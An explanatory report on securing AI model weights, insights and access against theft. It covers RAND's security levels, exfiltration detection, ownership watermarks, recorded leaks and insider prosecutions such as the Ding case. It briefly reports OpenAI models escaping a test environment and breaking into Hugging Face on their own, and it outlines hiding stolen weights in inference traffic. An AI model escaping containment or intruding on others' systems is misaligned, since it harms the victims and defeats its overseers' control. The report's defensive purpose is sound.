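# Protecting AI models from theft: security methods, proofs of ownership and their limits

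## What can be stolen, who might steal it and how protection is graded

An AI model is a large file of numbers plus the code that runs it. Producing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the owner usually has to keep it on machines that answer requests from the internet all day. Protecting models from theft is the part of computer security that aims to stop people from taking the file or the know-how behind it without permission, detect when they do, and show later that somebody else's model is a copy.

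### What weights are and why a copy works

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. To answer a question, the software splits it into tokens (short pieces of text) and turns these into numbers. Layer by layer, it multiplies the numbers by the weights and adds up the results, until the last layer gives a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This everyday use of a finished model is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

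Training sets a model's weights. A new model starts with more or less random weights, so it predicts badly. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how wrong the predictions were and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In pre-training, the first stage, this goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, for instance to follow instructions or read X-ray images. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and costs far less than pre-training, and anyone who has the weights, including a thief, can do it.

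A trained model's weights are numbers that hold the results of all the computing time, data and engineering used to produce them. A copy of the weights, run with the same code, does the same arithmetic and so gives answers of the same quality.

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, names two other requirements. One is computing power for inference, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Training a model legitimately costs far more. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

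Many of the owner's limits on what a model will do for its users are built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so anyone with a stolen copy can also remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version.

### Insights and abilities

A thief may want algorithmic insights rather than a model's weights. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper, whichever model it is used in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, gives as examples the transformer, the network design that most language models share, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Both are now public. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computation that a language model needed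 for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities from its answers, without breaking in. Many developers sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers without holding the weights. A customer can train another model on those answers, a method called distillation. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities but has its own weights.

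These assets differ greatly in size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An insight that fits on a page of around 3,000 characters is some 700 million times smaller, and an employee can memorize it or let it slip in conversation. Some insights are bulkier, such as a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Material for distillation is larger than a page of text but far smaller than the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Even at 5,000 words each, those examples would come to about 30 megabytes.

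Weights, insights and distillation also differ in how a thief can use them. Stolen weights work immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an insight is useful only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does. However, a thief with those resources can also use the insight in every later model. Distillation needs an existing model to start from and cannot by itself exceed the state of the art. These categories overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the insights that went into them.

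RAND concentrated on weights partly because of their size. Terabytes are easier to monitor than a page, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture. But size offers less protection on a busy service, which already sends out a lot of data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. An attacker who controlled its servers could hide a one-terabyte model in that traffic and get it all out in about a day. Moving protected data out this way is called exfiltration. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression shortens the time further.

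### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 framework begins by listing 38 attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are more or less ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw in outdated software; stealing or guessing credentials; breaking the access control system; and bypassing it, perhaps through a forgotten second copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, such as distillation; wiretaps and other unusual ways into data or networks; physical entry, up to military takeover; tampering through suppliers; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

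RAND included a route in its list if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Many of the routes work independently, so spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company that has patched every server can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

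RAND then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the size of the operation they can mount. Each class has all the abilities of those below it. The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to these classes, so a system is at SL3 if it can probably withstand an OC3 operation.

| Level | What it should withstand | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
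| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2): individual hackers, or capable groups making a modest effort | One capable professional with tools of their own, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with few resources but good access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help |
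| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines each level up to SL4 by the attackers a system "can likely" thwart, but for SL5 it requires only that one "could plausibly" claim the system can thwart them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It also drew up a benchmark for every level, listing the minimum measures a system would probably need. Each benchmark includes the measures for the levels below it.

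The grading rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff from AI companies and government, and asked them to rate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were to assume that the target was an average technology company with protection at about SL1. RAND generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that the measure blocks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The scores also apply only to a single operation. If ten groups independently try an attack that has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

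The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore fairly settled standards, but whether a system has reached SL4 depends a good deal on which expert judges it. RAND suspected that its ratings understate the threat, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

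The classes are also defined by the number of people involved, and in this respect the 2024 ratings are dated. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the start-up Hugging Face on their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that frontier models were closing the gap with the best attackers. If software can replace experienced staff, one person with $10,000 may be able to do what RAND expected to take a team of ten. Fewer systems would then meet the existing definition of SL3.

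### Insiders, and why nobody can take a theft back

An intruder has to acquire access rights inside the company, whereas an insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access the company granted. Door locks and password checks can work perfectly and still fail to stop an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define theft by the transfer, so someone who is allowed to see an insight but passes it to an outsider is acting without authorisation, even with a valid login.

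RAND puts insiders in OC3, alongside crime syndicates. Insiders have much less money and skill than a team of ten professionals, but stopping either takes a comparable investment. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company at SL2 has no particular reason to think it would stop a disgruntled researcher. It can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights and restricting what those people can do with them. The same steps hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

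A thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice for a long time. The owner also has no way to get the weights back, since a thief who returns a disk may have kept a duplicate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already stored it keep it, and the developer cannot make them install later fixes. The same applies to stolen weights that reach the public internet.

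### Preventing, detecting and proving

Prevention keeps the weights from being stolen. Detection means noticing a theft while it is happening or afterward. Proof of ownership comes later, when an owner finds a suspicious model and wants to show where it came from.

Detection has some value even when it cannot stop a theft. Rinberg and colleagues argue that any working detector forces the attacker to choose between taking a lot and risking discovery, or taking very little at a time. They distinguish thefts by speed. If 10,000 hijacked servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can react. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives the owner time to step in. One that lasts months or years may deliver a model that no longer has commercial value, though a model that could help somebody build a weapon would still be dangerous.

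Proving ownership of a stolen model requires a trait that survives in the copy. The owner can plant one in advance (a watermark) or look for one the model already has (a fingerprint). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers watermarks for this forensic purpose, along with measures that make the weights harder to steal. Because thieves rarely have a reason to leave a model unchanged, the owner usually has to determine whether the suspect model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of their own rather than an identical copy.

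How an owner can check whether a suspect model was stolen depends on their access to it. A white-box test needs the model's weights, which the owner can compare directly with the original's. A black-box test needs only the model's answers, so it also works through an API. Often only a black-box test is possible, because a thief who sells access to a stolen model has good reason to keep its weights private.

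Tests of either sort make mistakes, and so do the monitors that look for thefts in progress. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly identifies as copies, or the share of honest traffic that a monitor wrongly flags as an attack. Even a low rate can produce many errors. If an ownership test errs on one unrelated model in a hundred and an owner runs it on 2,000 of them, about 20 innocent developers will face an accusation. A monitor that errs on one honest answer in 10,000 will raise 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that sends ten million answers daily, and somebody has to investigate them. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real thefts.

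## Recorded leaks and break-ins

Few cases are publicly known in which outsiders got hold of an AI developer's models or secrets. The best known are eight incidents between 2022 and 2026. In three of them, a developer lost model weights. In the others, developers lost source code, information about how they train their models, or control over who could use a model. There are also a few court cases against insiders, such as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

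### Weights

In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style images, and stole its image model. The source code and weights soon appeared on file-sharing networks, and within days hobbyists were running the model on their own computers. The company confirmed the break-in and the loss of its software.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. The poster stayed anonymous. The leak apparently involved no break-in, and the most likely source is someone whose application Meta had approved.

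In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its API. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. Of these three cases, only NovelAI's involved a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given out the weights themselves and relied on the recipients to keep them private.

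### Source code

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a new version of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, on npm, a public library of software for developers. Companies that want to keep their source code secret normally publish a scrambled version that computers can run but people can hardly read. This release also contained a source map, a file that links the scrambled code back to the original, so anyone could read more than 512,000 lines of Anthropic's code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file the next day and posted the news on X, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

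Anthropic confirmed the leak that same day. In a statement to The Hacker News (2026), it blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. It withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had already copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It was the tool's second such leak in about a year, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*. None of this exposed any weights. A competitor could study how the tool works and look for unannounced features, but would still need a model to run it with.

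Also in 2026, thieves stole code from Mistral. A hacking group, TeamPCP, tampered with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces, so that programmers who installed it also installed a program that collected passwords and login keys. The group then offered to sell 450 Mistral repositories, about five gigabytes, for no more than $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the sellers said the files included code for training, fine-tuning and running models. They promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week.

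Mistral confirmed much less. It said the attackers had compromised a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software kits it publishes for other programmers. It denied that the affected data belonged to its core repositories, or that the attackers had reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. Both accounts could be true, since a minor repository can hold real training code. But the sellers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted money, and Mistral had customers to reassure. The size of the data limits what could have been lost. At two bytes per weight, five gigabytes would hold at most 2.5 billion weights, which is a small model by current standards, and the sellers were advertising code, not weights.

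### Training information

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology, and copied details from their conversations. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, they believed, had no ties to a foreign government.

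A 2026 breach at Mercor may have exposed training information from several AI developers at once. Mercor, a start-up worth $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such a supplier can know which abilities a developer is trying to improve and what kinds of training examples the developer uses. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP had planted code in it that stole credentials. Because programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, the attack reached what Mercor called "thousands of companies", even though the library's maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery.

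Mercor confirmed that it was one of them. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to show internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it is unclear how the gang got the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, even though the claims came under the Lapsus$ name.

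After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Benzinga, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI said the breach had not affected its users' data but that it was checking on its proprietary datasets. Meta may have known of a serious loss, but it might well have acted out of ordinary caution.

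### Use of a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

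The group needed little technical skill. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that they guessed the model's web address from what they knew of Anthropic's naming habits, with the help of details from the Mercor breach. The Next Web describes this as exploiting the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a supplier.

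Bloomberg's source backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but there is only the source's word for this. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

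The group took no weights and could only send requests to Anthropic's model. Once Anthropic noticed, it could stop them by cancelling the credentials, but a company has no such way to stop someone who holds stolen weights. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, about two weeks into the model's limited release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that they used it for harmless tasks, and SiliconANGLE adds that they reportedly avoided hacking to escape detection. A monitor that looks only for dangerous requests would miss users like these. Anthropic's statement suggests that it learned of them from Bloomberg, though it may have noticed something earlier without saying so.

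### Suppliers and partners as the way in

| Incident | What the developer lost | Way in | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | The company's own repositories | The files appeared online |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Probably an approved recipient | A link on 4chan |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | An internal system | A newspaper report, more than a year later |
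| Miqu, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee | An anonymous upload |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Anthropic's own packaging error | An outside researcher's post |
| Mercor, 2026 | Possibly training data and project details | Tampered LiteLLM software | A gang's claims and Mercor's confirmation |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's credentials | An anonymous source |
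| Mistral repositories, 2026 | Some source code | Tampered TanStack software | The thieves' advertisement |

Five of the eight incidents, including three of the four in 2026, came through suppliers, customers or other partners, if LLaMA's leaker was an approved recipient. Eight cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and companies may find it easier to admit an outsider's mistake than their own. Even so, the incidents show that a developer's own defences cover only part of the problem.

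The Mercor and Mistral attacks both began with free software packages that programmers routinely install. Modern programs rely on many such packages, and an installed package usually runs with the permissions of the person who installed it. Someone who slips malicious code into a popular package can therefore collect passwords from thousands of companies without choosing a target. TanStack's packages have more than 177 million downloads a week. An AI developer can check the packages it uses, but it has much less control over what its suppliers install.

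One breach can also help attackers carry out another. The tampering with LiteLLM exposed Mercor, and details from Mercor helped the forum members find Mythos. Those details included no passwords, but the group already had a contractor's login and lacked only the model's web address, which most people would not consider much of a secret.

Sharing a model with more organisations means more people could misuse their access or lose their credentials. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the companies that Anthropic had admitted, and that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner was estimating, but his view fits how the group got in, since one contractor was enough to let in a forum of hobbyists.

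What thieves obtain through a partner depends on what the partner holds. A data supplier has training information and an outside evaluator only needs to use the model, so neither needs the weights. Cloud companies that run a developer's models and customers that run them on their own machines do need a copy of the weights. This may partly explain why none of the four incidents in 2026 is known to have involved weights.

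### Why few thefts are known

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of the companies' defences. Khanna, who is from Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned that a theft of advanced weights could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the many reports of Chinese firms distilling American models with the few known cases of stolen weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none is known to have answered Khanna publicly by early December.

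Thefts may be more common than the known cases suggest. Most of the eight incidents became public because somebody wanted an audience or a buyer, or talked to a journalist. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu posted the files for everyone to download, and TeamPCP had to advertise to sell. An intelligence service that steals weights for its own use has no reason to publicize the theft, and it loses some of the benefit if the owner finds out.

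The lack of reported thefts of leading models' weights is stronger evidence that none have happened if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose that spies have stolen weights ten times, and that each theft independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If each theft had an even chance of becoming public, the figure would be about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance. It is probably high for criminals who sell or publish what they take, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that such criminals have not stolen a leading model's weights, but much weaker evidence that states have not.

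On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below security level 3 (SL3). That level is too low to stop most operations by leading state agencies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

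The government may not notice a theft either. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies, had fallen far behind. He blamed the shift of resources to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, although it has one for quantum technology. McMaster and the other former officials were arguing for more resources, and they discussed the ability to catch spies, not any particular theft of weights.

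A company that notices a theft may keep quiet about it. OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news for more than a year because its executives chose not to announce it. The public also relied on companies to disclose the cases in 2026 in which developers' models broke into other companies' systems during tests. The Next Web points out that the companies disclosed all of these incidents themselves and regulators caught none. Risk warnings in documents for investors do not show whether a theft has happened, because companies routinely list whatever might go wrong. For example, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company's filing for its stock market listing includes the risk that states, insiders or people hired under false identities could take its data.

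Some evidence suggests that thefts of leading weights are rare. Chinese firms have put a lot of effort into distilling American models, which would make less sense if they already had the weights. However, a spy agency might not share stolen weights with its country's companies, and a company with an older model's weights would still want to learn from a newer one. Lindner, by contrast, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random group on Discord could reach Mythos, China must already have done so. That is a guess about who can use the model, and being able to send requests to a model is far from being able to copy its weights.

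The data Khanna requested on attempted thefts, including failed ones, could be more informative than a count of known thefts. A company that regularly catches skilled intruders early has monitoring that works at least some of the time. If a company reports no attempts on an asset this valuable, it has probably missed some.

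## Insiders: the cases and what courts required

Court cases usually give more detail about a theft than company statements do, because prosecutors and plaintiffs must present evidence that the accused can challenge. The three most informative cases so far concern engineers at Google, xAI and OpenAI. None is known to involve model weights.

### What the law requires

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. To win a suit for misappropriation, the owner must show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had obtained it by theft, deceit or breach of confidence.

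Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, which covers copying or uploading a secret without permission. They must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They do not have to prove that anyone used the secret. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for each count.

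Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Federal judge Vince Chhabria held that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, and that the thief need not have disclosed the secret to anyone (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). The benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as financial. The offence is therefore broad, but the thief's intent or knowledge is often hard to prove.

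### How the documents left Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its data centres run AI programs efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying them on 21 May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He continued until spring 2023.

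Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. This design knowledge is closer to an algorithmic insight than to model weights.

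According to the indictment, Google used software to monitor and log data transfers, two-step logins, badge readers on doors and limits on network access for staff travelling in China. Google also had an alarm to detect when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places at once. These measures did not stop the uploads, and prosecutors said that routing data through the notes program helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

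Google first noticed an upload by Ding in December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account while he was in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Google cut off his network access and searched his past activity only after learning this. The search revealed the uploads of 2022 and 2023.

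By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last. The evidence had been in Google's logs throughout, but either nobody had looked for it or no automatic check had flagged it. Information about Ding's life outside the company finally prompted the search.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. So he made this extra copy within three weeks of his first interview, after he had signed the statement. An employer that suspects an insider of one unauthorised upload therefore has good reason to suspend access and check the logs before accepting any assurance.

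Some of Google's badge records were also false. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. An alarm that compares badge scans with logins works only if people use their own badges.

### Why the theft convictions stood

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one of espionage for each.

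His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. But according to the indictment, only staff whose work required it could see the secrets at issue. Both statements could be true, since prosecutors classed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets and the rest may have been much easier to open.

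The jury's verdict means that it considered Google's measures reasonable, even though they had failed. The law does not require protection good enough to stop the thief, so a company can meet this test and still be well short of SL3, the level at which it should withstand insiders. However, a developer that lets its whole staff read a valuable design makes the design easier to steal and lets a future defendant argue that the developer's measures were not reasonable.

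Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, also told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. This did not matter for the theft charges, because copying with the necessary intent is enough. When Chhabria upheld those convictions on 29 June, he cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding had told investors that he could reproduce Google's technology, and the prosecutors' case would have been weaker without such statements.

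### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 20 August Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions. Ding had uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to do business with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023. That evidence included an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and a company memo about selling to government agencies and universities. Chhabria concluded that a rational jury could not infer from it what Ding had intended months earlier.

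The judge said even the later evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone who did.

Prosecutors tried to close the gap in time by pointing to the download of December 2023, when Ding was already seeking state customers. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that this download was a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". The acquittal thus resulted partly from how prosecutors presented the case, and it does not rule out an espionage conviction on similar facts.

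The case exposes a difficulty that is likely to recur, because an insider can copy files while the opportunity lasts and look for a customer later. If the customer turns out to be a state, prosecutors have to show that the insider had that state in mind when taking the files, or treat some later act as a separate theft. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent to help a government.

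A defendant's ties to a state do not guarantee a quick conviction either. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft.

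The lack of proven use may help explain that low range. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's loss, and a large loss is hard to prove without evidence that a competitor built anything with the secrets. Sentences in other cases have been much longer. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company, including technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

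On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies. They were Zhisuan, three firms linked to the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and MiraclePlus itself, which had invested in Zhisuan. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets. This wording comes from the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first used in February against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to Baker McKenzie.

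Such sanctions do not require a jury to find that a foreign government stood to gain, and they can reach investors abroad whom an American court might never try. They probably have little effect on Zhisuan itself, since Ding's lawyers had already described it as defunct in a sentencing document quoted by Mint. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

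The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Ding planned to use Google's designs in his own company. When an employee leaves for an established competitor, the former employer may also want to hold the competitor responsible, which is much harder.

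In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself. Lin let xAI file a new complaint, which relied on OpenAI's recruitment of Li, including questions about his past projects and discussions about where he would fit in. She dismissed that version too on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she considered such questions a routine part of hiring. If they were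 enough for a lawsuit, any employer that asked applicants about their previous work could face one.

According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She called further attempts "futile" and barred xAI from bringing the claim again.

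At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so Lin did not decide whether any of xAI's secrets had reached OpenAI. The evidence on that question, such as messages between engineers or changes to OpenAI's code, would be inside OpenAI, and a plaintiff can normally demand it only after its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Before then, the owner needs some independent sign that the competitor asked for the secret or received it. Such signs are scarce when the secret is a training technique, because a competitor can use it privately and release only the finished model.

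The dismissal did not decide the case against Li. Neither Bloomberg Law's June account nor an October Wall Street Journal article that mentions the suit reports an outcome, so xAI's claim that he admitted to theft should be read as an allegation.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer from Saudi Arabia who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors accuse him of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison.

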